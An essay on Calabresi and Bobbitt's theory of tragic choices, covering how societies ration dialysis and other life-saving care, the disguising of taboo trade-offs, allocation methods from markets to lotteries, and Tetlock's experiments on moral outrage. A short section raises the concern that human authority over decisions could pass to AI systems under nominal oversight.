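# Tragic choices and the concealment of taboo trade-offs, from rationed medicine to authority handed to AI

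## Tragic choices, taboo trade-offs and the ways of hiding them

A tragic choice is an allocation of a scarce good on which life or dignity depends, where every method of allocation violates some value that the society holds basic. The American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt gave the phrase this meaning in their 1978 book *Tragic Choices*. Donor kidneys and intensive-care beds are standard examples. The subject interests lawyers, psychologists and philosophers because societies call life priceless but limit what they will spend to save it, often in a way that makes it appear that nobody set the limit.

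### Ten machines and twenty-five patients

Suppose a region has 10 dialysis machines and 25 patients whose kidneys have failed. Each machine can keep one patient alive, and the 15 patients without a machine will die.

Somebody decided that the region would have 10 machines and not 25. Calabresi and Bobbitt called this a first-order determination, a decision about how much of a scarce good there will be. Somebody must also decide which 10 patients get a machine, and this is a second-order determination, a decision about who gets the good that exists. Bioethicists now call the choice among patients micro-allocation. *Who decides who goes first?* (2025) uses the term for both deciding whom to treat first and, at worst, deciding who goes without.

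Officials set the number of machines earlier, in a budget, but that decision is easier to overlook than the choice among the 25 patients waiting for an answer. By the time the patients arrive, the number looks like a fact about the world. Some shortages do have technical causes. In *Rationing Expensive Lifesaving Medical Treatments* (1985), the law professor Maxwell Mehlman gives the example of penicillin during the Second World War, which ran short because nobody yet knew how to synthesise it. But he also warns that a shortage can look technical when its cause is economic. Blood would probably be less scarce if hospitals paid donors more.

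Intensive care is a clearer case. According to figures Mehlman cites, American hospitals of that period generally chose to provide enough intensive-care places for only 80 to 90 per cent of the patients who might need one. The remaining 10 to 20 per cent would either be turned away or displace somebody already in a bed. Staff in one Washington hospital's unit refused 23 patients in eight months, mainly because they had too few nurses. A doctor there who turned a patient away was making a second-order determination within limits set by somebody else's first-order determination.

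The same article puts the cost of dialysis at about $30,000 per patient per year, so the region could treat its other 15 patients for about $450,000 a year. Perhaps it should not, since the money might save more people elsewhere. But a region that discusses only the fairest way to pick 10 patients leaves out the decision about whether to spend that money.

When the officials set the number of machines, most of the 25 had not yet fallen ill. The officials were deciding about statistical lives, meaning expected deaths among many people when nobody knows who will die. The doctor who chooses among the 25 is deciding about identified lives, those of known people.

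Every method of choosing violates some value. If the region treats patients in order of arrival, it treats them as equals, but some machines will go to people with little time left while others who could have lived for decades die. Ranking patients by expected survival saves more years of life, but it tells some people that their lives count for less. Hoffmaster and Hooker (2013), in *Tragic Choices and Moral Compromise*, describe this conflict in the United States, where a committee on kidney transplants had spent almost a decade trying to revise a rule that prioritized waiting time. Similar conflicts arise with all four methods that Kirkus Reviews listed in its 1978 notice of Calabresi and Bobbitt's book, which are markets, political bodies, lotteries and custom.

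Hoffmaster and Hooker read Calabresi and Bobbitt as giving public policy two goals, to limit the tragedy and to deal with whatever tragedy remains in the least offensive way. How much a method offends people depends partly on what it does to them and partly on how much of it they can see, so officials can make an allocation less offensive by hiding more of it, without changing who lives.

### Sacred values and three kinds of trade-off

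In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one to which a moral community gives "infinite or transcendental significance", so that its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods or exchange it for them. Sacred values need not be religious. Life is the obvious case, and the paper also mentions honour, love and justice.

With this definition it is possible to separate three kinds of trade-off:

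- In a routine trade-off, people exchange one ordinary good for another. The region's health office sells a car park to pay for a new roof.
- In a taboo trade-off, they exchange a sacred value for an ordinary one. The office declines to buy an eleventh machine, knowing that a patient will die, because it wants to save $30,000.
- In a tragic trade-off, they exchange one sacred value for another. A doctor gives the last machine to a patient of 50, and a patient of 80 dies.

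Deciding how many machines to buy usually involves a taboo trade-off, and choosing among the patients usually involves a tragic one, but not always. If the region auctioned its 10 machines, the choice among patients would become taboo as well. If the $30,000 would otherwise buy incubators for newborns, the decision not to buy the eleventh machine is tragic, because it sets lives against lives. Officials can describe almost any sum in a health budget as some other patient's treatment, so whether a trade-off appears taboo or tragic depends largely on the description they choose.

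Tetlock and colleagues argue that difficulty only partly explains why people resist taboo trade-offs, since shoppers compare apples with oranges every week without shame, and that comparison is difficult too. Taboo trade-offs also involve what philosophers call constitutive incommensurability, which means that comparing two values damages one of them. Tetlock and colleagues summarise this as "To compare is to destroy." A mother who works out what price she would accept for her child may calculate it correctly, but other people will doubt that she is a good mother.

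Two details in these definitions help explain why concealment is so common. Tetlock and colleagues add in a footnote that sacred values are defined by what a community declares, and that its members' choices may contradict the declaration. In the earlier *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock (1997) define a taboo trade-off as an *explicit* comparison or transaction that violates deeply held intuitions about certain relationships and the values that go with them. A community can therefore keep declaring life priceless while putting a price on it, as long as nobody makes the price explicit.

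An official who must keep within a budget therefore has a motive for staying vague. Fiske and Tetlock predict that such decision-makers will delay the trade-off, pass it to others, or obscure it if they cannot avoid it. They add that reasoning honestly and openly about the trade-off is probably the least effective strategy, at least in terms of political expediency. These predictions come from a theory of social relationships, which they supported with pilot data, and need testing against what officials have done. Tetlock's later experiments examine how observers react when they catch someone making such a trade-off.

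### What philosophers mean by "tragic"

Philosophers use "tragic choice" differently, to mean a moral conflict that leaves regret however the person resolves it. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher 2022) takes this idea from Bernard Williams and Lisa Tessman. Tessman distinguishes moral conflicts in general, where one obligation may override and cancel another, from moral dilemmas, where a person cannot meet both obligations and neither outweighs the other. The unmet obligation leaves what philosophers call a moral remainder. The doctor who treated the 50-year-old patient may have chosen as well as anyone could and still owe the other patient's family at least an explanation and an apology.

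Not everyone accepts that such dilemmas exist. One objection is that "ought" implies "can", so a doctor who cannot save both patients was never obliged to save both and leaves no obligation unmet. Consequentialists object that the doctor should work out which choice does more good, for instance in quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by the patient's health), and that the larger obligation then determines what she should do.

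Williams and Tessman's reply, as Danaher presents it, appeals to experience. Someone who gives to a deworming charity because it does more good per dollar than a local homelessness charity does not stop thinking about the homeless. I think this is good evidence that regret remains after the donor has worked out which charity does more good. Whether an obligation to the homeless also remains is a separate question, because a consequentialist can accept that the donor feels regret and still deny that the donor failed an obligation.

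Calabresi and Bobbitt's sense does not depend on settling that dispute, because it concerns societies and their methods, not one person's conscience. A situation can also fit one sense without fitting the other. A doctor alone at a roadside with two injured strangers faces a dilemma in the philosophers' sense, although no society is allocating anything. Now suppose that the region picks its 10 patients by lottery and a clerk draws the names. Neither the clerk nor the doctor who connects the winners to the machines faces a dilemma. The allocation is still tragic in the social sense, since 15 people die under a method that ignores how much each of them stood to gain. A society can therefore spare everyone who carries out an allocation from a dilemma and still be making a tragic choice. From here on, "tragic choice" has the social sense unless a philosopher is using the term.

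### Five forms of disguise

A disguise is any arrangement by which people make a trade-off without appearing to make one. Five forms cover most cases, and the region could use any of them:

- Secrecy: a committee picks the 10 patients in private and publishes neither its criteria nor its minutes.
- Vague language: the rules promise dialysis to every patient for whom it is "appropriate".
- Relabelling: doctors record the other 15 as medically unsuitable, when the real obstacle is the number of machines.
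- Spreading the decision over many people or years: a ministry trims the budget, a hospital postpones a purchase, a clinic lengthens its waiting list, and nobody ever decides that 15 people will go without.
- Handing the decision to a body that need not give reasons: a panel of citizens returns 10 names and no explanation.

Vague language differs from relabelling in that a vague phrase is loose enough to include the true reason, whereas a false label substitutes another. Medicare, the American programme that insures mainly older people, offers an example of vagueness. By law it pays only for treatment that is "reasonable and necessary", a phrase that does not mention money. In 1979 the agency in charge accepted that heart transplants at a single centre, Stanford, met this standard, but it withdrew the acceptance nine months later. Mehlman reports that cost-effectiveness and long-term economic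 consequences were among the questions the agency said it could not yet answer. The agency published that list, so the role of cost was only partly concealed, but a patient who read only the statute would not have guessed that cost was considered.

The best-known example of relabelling is futility. *Moral Principles and Legal Practice* (Francis, 2002) reviews a book by the physician and lawyer David Orentlicher, who discusses doctors' refusals of life-sustaining treatment on the ground that it would be "futile". The word suggests that the treatment would not work, but in some cases it stands in for a decision to ration, which would have been more public. Orentlicher argues that a society may be justified in avoiding clear statements of principle where moral conflict is deep.

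Dispersal takes the least effort, because health systems already divide their decisions. *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge* (2021) describes how governments set budgets, health organisations buy equipment and write guidelines, and people at lower levels make further choices about patients. Much of the resulting rationing is implicit, meaning that budgets, queues and clinical discretion limit care without a stated rule. Explicit rationing uses published rules or thresholds.

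A lottery goes further than a panel that gives no reasons, because there are none to give. Perry and Zarsky (2022), in *Tragic Allocation Challenges in the COVID-19 Era*, note that lotteries, and most likely queues, allow the decision-maker to keep a clean conscience. They count this as an advantage for exhausted hospital staff. The drawback is that the patients' life stories are left out of the discussion. But a lottery doesn't necessarily hide the trade-off. Everybody can see what is happening if a region announces that it has 10 machines for 25 people and will draw lots in the town hall.

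### Disguise without deceit

Trade-offs like these can stay hidden without anyone lying or even planning it. In a later book, Calabresi imagined an evil deity who offers a society a gift that will make life more enjoyable, in exchange for killing 1,000 people a year, chosen at random, in a horrible way. The gift stands for the car, as Hackney (2014) recounts in an article on Calabresi's legal thought. People shy away from the thought that others die for their enjoyment, although this happens all the time. They can avoid it even when nobody hides the number of road deaths, because they face the trade-off as many separate decisions to buy a car or widen a road, and never as an offer like the deity's.

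A formula can have a similar effect. Newdick, Sheehan and Dunn (2020), in *Tragic choices in intensive care during the COVID-19 pandemic*, discuss proposals for national guidance that would use a calculation to decide who gets a bed. They understand that a metric appeals to people because it makes a terribly difficult problem seem manageable. But they argue that it moves the difficulty into the algorithm, where people no longer see it, and leads them to expect a consistency of outcome that nobody can deliver. A committee could write such a formula in good faith, publish it in full, and still leave most readers unaware of how much reasonable disagreement lies behind the weights.

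If disguise does not require intent, the concept could cover everything. The philosopher W. T. Jones raised a related worry in *Impossible Choices*, a paper for a symposium in which Calabresi took part. He found several ambiguities in how *Tragic Choices* treats choice itself. It seems reasonable to say that the region "chose" 15 deaths, even if no official ever considered buying 25 machines, provided that some official could have raised the number of machines. By that test, the wartime shortage of penicillin was not a disguise, because nobody could have provided more. A second condition is that the arrangement itself must keep the trade-off out of sight. Where officials state the trade-off plainly and the public takes no interest, the problem is inattention rather than disguise.

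### Formal title and actual power

The trade-offs so far have involved giving up a life, but people can also give up authority. Human authority means people's actual power to decide a matter, as distinct from their formal title to decide it. Suppose a computer system now ranks the region's 25 patients and the medical director signs the list. If she has time to read the files, understands the ranking and can change it, she has authority as well as the title. If she receives the list ten minutes before the deadline, without reasons, and would be reprimanded for departing from it, she has only the title. The second case is nominal human oversight, in which a person formally approves or reviews decisions but lacks the time, information or power to decide differently.

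A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible. Danaher takes the minority view that some of these gaps are welcome when the choice is tragic. Agency laundering means obscuring one's own responsibility for an outcome by handing the decision to someone or something else. The director's superiors would be guilty of it if they bought the ranking system, set its criteria, and then told the families that the computer had decided.

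People's authority to decide might pass to AI systems in the way that the region's 15 patients lost their treatment, with a person still formally in charge and without anybody openly deciding to give the authority up. Whether this happens depends partly on whether people regard human authority as a sacred value. If they see it as an ordinary good that they can trade for speed or savings, they have no taboo to get around and little reason to disguise the trade. It also depends on whether the five forms work as well for authority as they have for medical care. They might work better, for at least one reason: a loss of authority can be harder to detect. When the region withholds dialysis, somebody can eventually count the deaths, but a director who has lost the power to change the list still signs it, so the loss may go unnoticed.

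## Calabresi and Bobbitt's theory of tragic allocation

In *Tragic Choices*, Calabresi and Bobbitt start from the claim that a society runs short of a vital good because it "is not prepared to forgo other goods and benefits" in the quantity that would end the shortage (quoted in Tejani, *Calabresi's invite*, 2024). On this view, doing nothing is also a choice, so a region that never discusses dialysis has still chosen how many machines it will have.

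Calabresi and Bobbitt hold that an efficient allocation is not enough, because people also expect honesty and equality, and that these demands conflict with one another and with efficiency. One resulting contradiction is that people call life priceless yet put a price on it. *Fair allocation systems* (2022), a chapter in a book on transparency, adds that people believe everyone is equal before the law, although money buys a better chance in court. Because such beliefs conflict, no method of allocation can honour them all.

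Choosing also does harm, apart from the harm of going without. An auction and a lottery might save the same 10 patients, but the families of the other 15 would learn different things about how their neighbours regard them. Calabresi and Bobbitt call such harms process costs and judge each method partly by them.

### How a budget becomes a fact of nature

Suppose the region's finance officer sets the number of machines in March and a hospital doctor chooses among the patients in October. The officer can truthfully say that she did not choose which patients would die, and the doctor that he did not cause the shortage, even though another $450,000 would have prevented all 15 deaths.

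Separating the first-order determination from the second-order one also lets people honour thrift when the number is set in March and equality when the doctor chooses patients in October. If the doctor chooses with great care, people are reassured that the region values its patients equally, and they argue about whether he chose fairly. Few argue about the number 10, because in March there was no rejected patient to object to it.

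The separation can break down when people find the choice among patients intolerable. After a Seattle committee's selection of dialysis patients became notorious, the US Congress avoided deciding who should get a machine by paying for everyone. The New York Review of Books reported that the federal programme had offered unlimited coverage since 1973 and had come to cost $3 billion a year for 150,000 patients, or $20,000 each. Three bioethicists whose books the article discussed agreed that the country should not repeat this for other treatments. One of them, John Kilner, dismissed as a myth the idea that Americans could afford to treat every terminal disease.

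### Markets

In a pure market, nobody sets the number of machines. If a machine costs $30,000 a year to run, firms will supply one to anybody who can pay $30,000, and the patients who cannot pay will die. If 12 of the 25 patients have the money, there will be 12 machines. The two determinations merge, and no official ranks one patient against another. A market therefore protects individual choice and keeps the state from judging anyone's worth. But it violates equality, because wealth determines who lives, and it contradicts the belief that life has no price.

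The violation is starker if the region keeps its 10 machines and auctions access to them, because a retired banker with one year to live could outbid a bus driver with thirty years to live.

Calabresi and Bobbitt call the process cost of markets the "cost of costing", meaning the harm people suffer when somebody prices a good they think should have no price. In *The Future of Law and Economics* (2016), Calabresi divided this discomfort into two complaints, as Tejani explains. People do not want some goods priced at all. They tolerate prices for others, such as education, but object when the rich outbid the poor. People make both complaints about life-saving treatment.

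A modified market can answer the complaint about wealth. The Cato Institute describes several schemes from Calabresi's later book for recruiting soldiers. In one, the army pays rich volunteers a lot and poor ones little, which would attract the rich and deter the poor. In another, the state taxes the richest heavily for staying out and pays the poor to join. Calabresi admitted that all the schemes had obvious problems.

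The region could borrow the idea by counting each bid as a share of the bidder's wealth, so that the bus driver could compete equally with the banker. But most people bidding for their lives would offer nearly everything they own, so the bids would no longer distinguish them. Officials would also have to audit the finances of 25 dying people, and they would still be putting a price on the machines.

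### Officials who must explain themselves

The region could instead give the choice to an elected council, which would publish its criteria and defend them at the next election. This protects honesty and popular control, and lets the council consider need, age or family. But it violates the belief that all lives have equal worth, because the council must declare on everybody's behalf whose life counts for more.

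Suppose the council awards one point for each year of a patient's life expectancy and five points for each dependent child. The tenth patient scores 31 and the eleventh scores 30. The eleventh can read in the local newspaper that two more years of life expectancy would have saved her. A losing bidder at an auction can blame her lack of savings, but this patient knows that her own representatives ranked her below the cutoff.

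The criteria are also hard to choose. In *Taming Chance*, the social theorist Elster (1987) asks how anyone could compare a tax lawyer's usefulness to society with a public defender's, or a teenager's need with a middle-aged man's. He does describe one public ranking that worked, the points system the American army used to decide the order in which soldiers went home at the end of the Second World War. Soldiers earned points mainly for the length and danger of their service, with an allowance for dependants, and the army surveyed soldiers and civilians carefully before fixing the weights. Elster thinks the system succeeded because the army could easily measure a soldier's contribution and nearly everyone agreed that contribution mattered most. There is no such measure for dialysis patients. People even disagree about who should write the criteria, and *Who decides who goes first?* discusses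 whether the task belongs to physicians or to political representatives.

### Juries

In a modified form of the political method, the body that decides doesn't have to explain its choices. Calabresi and Bobbitt call such bodies "aresponsible" agencies, and their model is the jury. In the region, twelve residents would hear evidence about the 25 patients, choose 10, and disband without giving reasons.

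Juries are attractive because they give every patient individual attention from ordinary members of the community, who can apply its values without stating them. A jury that gives the last machine to a mother of three never has to announce that parents count for more. This concealment violates honesty. The method also violates equality, in the sense of treating like cases alike, because next year's jury may weigh the same facts differently. The process burdens jurors, who must live with their decisions, and rejected patients, who may suspect prejudice but have no reasons to appeal against.

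Courts already tolerate much of this vagueness. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998), in *Second-Order Decisions*, point out that judges have refused to attach a number, such as 97 per cent certainty, to proof "beyond a reasonable doubt", partly because the standard must cover a variety of crimes and defendants. Calabresi and Bobbitt's theory suggests another reason, that citizens would learn from a published number how much risk of convicting an innocent person the courts accept.

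Repeated decisions make the trade-off harder to conceal. After five years, the region's juries will have awarded 50 machines. If 40 went to married patients with jobs, a journalist can infer a rule favoring such patients, even though no juror stated it.

### Lotteries

If the region draws names, each of the 25 patients has a 40 per cent chance. A lottery protects the simplest form of equality because nobody ranks the patients. But it violates the expectation that a decision about life should rest on reasons, since a patient with a month to live may be chosen over one with thirty years.

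Elster thinks there are two good arguments for drawing lots. The first is indeterminacy, meaning that officials may find no relevant difference between the candidates, or none worth the time and resources needed to find it. Some patients might die while a committee refined its scores. The second concerns incentives, since nobody can improve her chances in a fair draw by bribing an official or by damaging her own health, as men in many societies have done to avoid military service. Elster rejects the stronger claim that fairness always requires equal chances. He argues that a patient who will certainly die within weeks should not be a candidate for a kidney.

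One compromise is to weight the draw. The philosopher John Broome suggested to Elster that each person's chance should match the strength of their claim. Suppose that 10 of the region's patients can expect 15 more years on dialysis and the other 15 can expect 10. If chances are proportional to expected years, each patient in the first group has a one in two chance of getting a machine, and each patient in the second has a one in three chance. If the region also fixes the number of winners from each group in advance, each group gets five machines. The table compares this weighted draw with an even draw and a direct choice.

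| Method | Machines to patients expecting 15 years | Machines to patients expecting 10 years | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even lottery (on average) | 4 | 6 | 120 |
| Weighted lottery | 5 | 5 | 125 |
| Direct choice of longest survival | 10 | 0 | 150 |

Elster tentatively opposed Broome's proposal because he thought that once people had agreed to allocate by need, those in greatest need would find it monstrously unjust to die while others with much weaker claims lived. Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, likewise argues that decision-makers should typically give the resource directly to whoever has the strongest claim. The disagreement with defenders of lotteries is narrower than that title suggests, since Bond, Sandman and Gustavsson (2025), in *Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy when allocating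 resources*, propose a draw among drugs for rare diseases only where other considerations don't settle which one to fund.

On process costs, Calabresi and Bobbitt claimed that the arbitrariness of a lottery makes the losers feel "helpless and depersonalized". Boyle (2008), in *Choices both tragic and gay*, quotes the line and objects that they produced no evidence for it. Elster cites a little evidence, from a study of the American draft lottery in which men who drew bad numbers tended to lose self-esteem. He connects this with research on people who believe that the world is basically just and therefore look for some fault in the victims of bad luck, including themselves. He also says that other findings point in different directions, and a healthy man facing conscription is in a different position from a patient facing death.

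Boyle hypothesizes that a loss hurts more when the prize is large and the pool is small, so a draft that covers millions of young men would be easier to bear than a draw between two patients for one kidney. If he is right, the region could defend its lottery more easily by joining a national draw, even though the same proportion of patients would die.

Lotteries remain rare in medicine. *Lottery or Triage?* gives Oregon's draw for places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, as an unusual example. It also describes a widely cited proposal from the first phase of the COVID-19 pandemic to select randomly among patients with similar prognoses. Elster argues that lotteries are rare because people prefer what he calls "the rituals of reason" to admitting that reason cannot settle the choice. They keep looking for a difference between two candidates until they find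 one. That habit would keep lotteries rare even in a society with nothing to hide, which is a reason not to attribute every avoidance of lotteries to concealment.

### Custom

The fourth method is custom, in which people follow an inherited practice and nobody appears to choose. According to *Fair allocation systems*, Calabresi and Bobbitt regard it as an attitude that informs the other three. When a political body is not held accountable, or a market excludes outsiders, people are allocating by custom, whatever they call it.

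Family doctors in the region might be in the habit of not sending patients over 60 to the kidney clinic. Ten patients then arrive for 10 machines, so the hospital turns nobody away. The other 15 die at home, and their families think the cause was old age.

Custom protects social peace better than any other method, and while it lasts its process costs are close to nothing. It violates honesty completely, and usually equality as well, since an unexamined habit can preserve the prejudices people held when it began. It is also fragile. Once a newspaper reports that referrals stop at 60, the doctors must either defend that age as a rule or abandon it, and a council vote cannot make the public unaware of the practice again.

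### Why no method lasts

Calabresi and Bobbitt conclude that societies seldom settle on one method. Kirkus Reviews summarised the pattern as a cycle in which people invoke a neglected value against the accepted method, reform the method, and later challenge the reform.

In one possible cycle, the region begins with custom until a reporter discovers the age limit. The council switches to published points, which restore honesty, but then the patient with 30 points appears on television. A jury takes over and decides without scores, but after some years its preference for married people becomes plain. The council turns to a lottery, and in the second draw a man with terminal cancer wins a machine while a young mother loses. People demand that somebody use judgment, so the council appoints a panel of doctors, who gradually develop habits about whom to accept.

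Each change addresses a real complaint and lets people reaffirm the value that the previous method neglected. As a result, the region honours all its values over several decades, though never all at the same time. A new method also starts with a clean record, because the pattern of deaths that discredits a method takes years to build up.

Calabresi and Bobbitt think no best method exists, so on their account the region is neither learning which method is best nor simply failing to learn. Later philosophy gives this view some support. *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources* argues that people who care about both total health and need will sometimes find that their values do not determine a best distribution. But a society can still get a worse result than it has to. If the region in the example above had used the weighted lottery instead of the even one, it would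 have gained five years of life but given up some equality, and the theory of cycles provides no way to judge whether that exchange is a good one.

### Deciding how to decide

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit discuss some of the same practices in their study of how people avoid decisions or make them less burdensome. They call the choice of such a strategy a "second-order decision", which is easily confused with Calabresi and Bobbitt's "second-order determination". Calabresi and Bobbitt's term refers to picking the 10 patients, whereas Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's refers to the earlier decision to pick them by lottery or by jury.

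They assume that rational people try to minimise the combined burden of deciding and harm from mistakes. The burden of deciding includes time and money, as well as unpopularity, anxiety, remorse and guilt. The strategies differ in when that burden falls and on whom. A coin toss takes little thought before or during the choice. A fixed rule, such as the council's points, takes a lot of thought beforehand and little afterwards. Delegation is easy for those who delegate but hard for whoever receives the task, as it would be for the region's jurors.

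They then add a qualification close to the argument of *Tragic Choices*, that people may want to avoid responsibility even for decisions they would make correctly. The sixteenth-century jurist Jean Bodin recommended independent judges partly because a king could then blame somebody else for a necessary but unpopular judgment. A modern president can blame the central bank. People also take steps to stay ignorant, as politicians do when they preserve "plausible deniability". A finance officer who never asks how many residents will need dialysis protects herself in this way. When the stakes are so high that nobody wants to be responsible for the result, people may pick at random, as they might pick a brand of toothpaste when the stakes are trivial.

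This account improves on Calabresi and Bobbitt's by identifying who bears each burden. It can explain that a council appoints a jury to spare itself some unpopularity, without any claim about what "society" wants. The account is weaker on mistakes. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit define a mistake as a suboptimal outcome by whatever criterion people use, but in a tragic choice people hold several criteria and will not give any of them up. If the banker wins an auction, the outcome is a mistake when judged by years saved but not by willingness to pay.

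The two accounts can be combined. If publicity gradually makes a method more unpopular, officials will replace it when the embarrassment of keeping it exceeds the trouble of changing it. Changes of method should then follow scandals more closely than they follow rises in deaths, and a historian could check this.

### Subterfuge and honesty

Readers could easily take *Tragic Choices* as a defence of well-managed deception, and lawyers have taken the idea that way. *Beyond Candor*, an article on how judges reason, mentions a list of five reasons for judges to lie, one of which is tragic choices. The legal scholar David Shapiro defended candour against all five.

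Calabresi and Bobbitt themselves are more ambivalent. They accept that subterfuge can bring peace for a while. But in the passage that *Fair allocation systems* quotes, they call honesty "the most influential brace in the tragic equilibrium", because it lets people know what they are accepting and so "reclaim our humanity and struggle against indignity". They object to disguise partly on practical grounds, since the peace ends when somebody exposes the arrangement. They also object on principle, because people expect an allocation to respect honesty as well as equality, and officials who hide a violation of equality violate both.

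This is hard to reconcile with the cost of costing, because if people suffer when they see a price on life, an honest government will make them suffer more. A government might reconcile the two by being honest about the sacrifice without disclosing every comparison between patients. The region could announce that it will not spend another $450,000 and that 15 people will die as a result, and then let a jury choose patients without giving reasons. Residents would know what they had accepted, and no patient would have to read her score. But a council that made such an announcement might well lose the next election to rivals who promised dialysis for all "appropriate" patients.

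### Can the theory be wrong?

A theory of cycles can fit almost any history. Calabresi and Bobbitt can explain a country's change of method by saying that people noticed a violation, and fifty years with the same method by saying that the violation stayed hidden. Kirkus Reviews complained in 1978 that the book had no theoretical framework for the tension between values and methods. The complaint is fair, because Calabresi and Bobbitt give no rule for how long a method should last or which one should follow it.

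The theory does make some predictions that could prove false. When people learn that a method violates a particular value, they should move towards one that protects it, so a scandal about secret age limits should lead to published criteria rather than a more secretive panel. A method that visibly violates a value should also come under steady pressure. The American army's points system fits this second prediction poorly, because it ranked men publicly and still succeeded. Elster's explanation is that people agreed on what mattered, which suggests that the theory applies only where basic values conflict in practice, not wherever something important is scarce.

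Another problem with saying that the arrangement spared "society" a painful conflict is that it benefited some people while harming others. The 15 patients, the ten patients, the finance officer and the several hundred thousand taxpayers did not all have the same interest in avoiding that conflict. If the region has a million residents, not buying the machines saved each of them 45 cents a year. The officials gained more, because they escaped blame. The 15 patients lost their lives, and the disguise also took away their chance to campaign for the money while it could still help them.

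Critics made a related point about economic analysis of law in general. Hackney (2014), in *Guido Calabresi and the Construction of Contemporary American Legal Theory*, recalls Ed Baker's argument that people with the power to choose rules will choose starting points that favour the ruling class. Calabresi acknowledged the issue in a later book, writing that a great increase in the life-years of the very rich is not a gain if it comes from shortening the lives of the very poor. This gives him a reason to condemn some disguises more than others, but it still does not explain who maintains them.

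There is also a moral objection to counting process costs at all. Tuzet (2019), in *Calabresi and Mill*, concludes that "third-party moral costs", such as a stranger's distress at an organ sale, are incompatible with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which permits society to restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. In the region, if residents' distress at an auction counts against auctions, their distress at seeing a former prisoner receive a machine might count against treating him. Tuzet finds no straightforward way to decide which distress deserves weight, at least for anyone who accepts several basic values.

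Calabresi later described *Tragic Choices* as a "more or less explicit appeal to anthropology for help" with questions like these. Tejani argues that the appeal went largely unanswered. One likely reason is that law schools had few anthropologists. In 2012 the top 34 American law faculties included 120 people with doctorates in economics and 6 with doctorates in anthropology.

Tejani's answer to the appeal is "situated valuation", which means studying what a good is worth to people in their own setting, including what they would pay for it, what it means to them and whether they think it right to trade it. His model is the sociologist Matthew Desmond, who spent more than a year among poor tenants in Milwaukee to learn what housing and eviction meant to them. An anthropologist in the region could do something similar before the council acted. She might find that families resent a points table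 but accept a doctor's judgment, or the reverse, and could then predict which method would fail first. Making that prediction before the scandal would repair much of what is wrong with the theory. But Tejani develops the idea mainly for policies on inequality, and the fieldwork on life-saving treatment has yet to be done.

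## Experiments on how people react to taboo trade-offs

Calabresi and Bobbitt's "cost of costing" is a claim about how people feel, but they did not measure those feelings. In the 1990s, psychologists asked people how they felt about various purchases and about officials who weighed money against a life. The answers support the claim that pricing a life upsets people, and suggest which parts of a decision an official has most reason to hide.

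### Votes, kidneys and house cleaning

Between 1991 and 1994, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political organisations, ranging from libertarians to Marxists. They asked the students to imagine having the power to allow or forbid 14 kinds of purchase. Five were routine, such as buying food or paying a lawyer. The other nine involved things that most Americans think nobody should sell, including votes, organs for transplant, adoption rights for orphans, and the services of a substitute to serve the buyer's prison sentence.

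The students rated on 7-point scales how angry each purchase made them, whether a person who would permit it was cruel or crazy, and whether they would want to end a conversation about it. The researchers combined these answers into an index of moral outrage, which averaged 2.68 for routine trade-offs and 4.48 for taboo ones. The taboo average is only a little above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical reaction was closer to firm disapproval than to fury.

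Reactions differed greatly by political group. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all objected to the taboo purchases, but the libertarians showed hardly any annoyance. There were only 12 libertarians, and in written comments they saved their anger for people they saw as busybodies who invent harms to third parties. Socialists also disliked the routine purchases more than anyone else did, and liberals minded payments to doctors and lawyers more than conservatives did. These differences fit the definition of a sacred value as one that a particular community declares sacred. An auction of dialysis machines would offend most of the region's residents, but its libertarians might not object.

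Tetlock and colleagues also looked for "moral cleansing", their term for acts that reaffirm a value after something has threatened it. They asked the students whether they would volunteer against a fictitious ballot measure to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before reading the list of purchases and half afterwards. Willingness averaged 4.35 among liberals who answered before and 5.68 among those who answered after. For conservatives, the averages were 4.48 and 5.46. The order made little difference among libertarians and socialists. Merely thinking about such purchases may have made the students feel tainted, or the list may have made the political threat seem more real. Tetlock and colleagues accept that their design cannot separate these explanations.

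### A boy, a liver and a million dollars

The second experiment uses a choice more like those a health official makes. Each of 228 participants read one version of a story about Robert, a hospital director who must decide whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a new liver. In the taboo version, the transplant will cost $1,000,000, which the hospital could spend on better equipment and on salaries to attract talented doctors. In the tragic version, the hospital has one liver, and an equally sick six-year-old needs it too.

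The researchers varied two more details. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it only after much thought. He then either saved Johnny or did not. This gave eight versions, and the table shows the average outrage each provoked.

| Robert's decision | After long, difficult thought | Quickly and easily |
|---|---|---|
| Money or Johnny: keeps the money for the hospital | 5.71 | 5.14 |
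| Money or Johnny: saves Johnny | 3.43 | 1.51 |
| Two boys: saves the other boy | 3.33 | 4.31 |
| Two boys: saves Johnny | 3.05 | 4.43 |

People judged Robert more harshly for thinking a long time when he chose between money and a life, but more kindly for it when he chose between two lives, whichever boy he saved. The effect was clearest when he chose to save Johnny rather than the money. Johnny got the liver whether the decision was easy or hard, but outrage was almost two points higher when Robert had to think hard about it.

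Tetlock and colleagues explain the reversal by constitutive incommensurability. If comparing Johnny's life with money degrades it, a longer comparison degrades it more. Comparing two boys' lives degrades neither, so thinking for a long time shows respect for both.

A simpler explanation is that observers treat the delay as evidence about Robert's character, which would make their outrage fairly sensible. A director who saves Johnny at once evidently never saw the money as a serious alternative, whereas one who agonises might refuse the next child. Tetlock and colleagues suggest something similar to explain another result. Participants were keener to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign when Robert had thought long and hard about the money (5.33) than when he had decided quickly (4.46), even if he had saved the boy. They may have felt that it had been a close call.

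In this design, every slow decision was also difficult and every quick one was easy, so it is unclear whether participants objected to the time taken or to the doubt. They might have judged a director less harshly for taking a month because of paperwork.

Participants treated the taboo version as a choice between money and a life, which is also odd, because better equipment and more talented doctors would presumably save other patients. The story did not mention those patients, and participants apparently did not think of them.

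### What officials stand to gain

Suppose the region's finance officer is deciding whether to buy an eleventh dialysis machine. If she bought it after a three-month inquiry into whether a life is worth $30,000, people would trust her somewhat less than if she had bought it at once. That is a bad incentive, because the inquiry might have found a way to save two lives with the same money.

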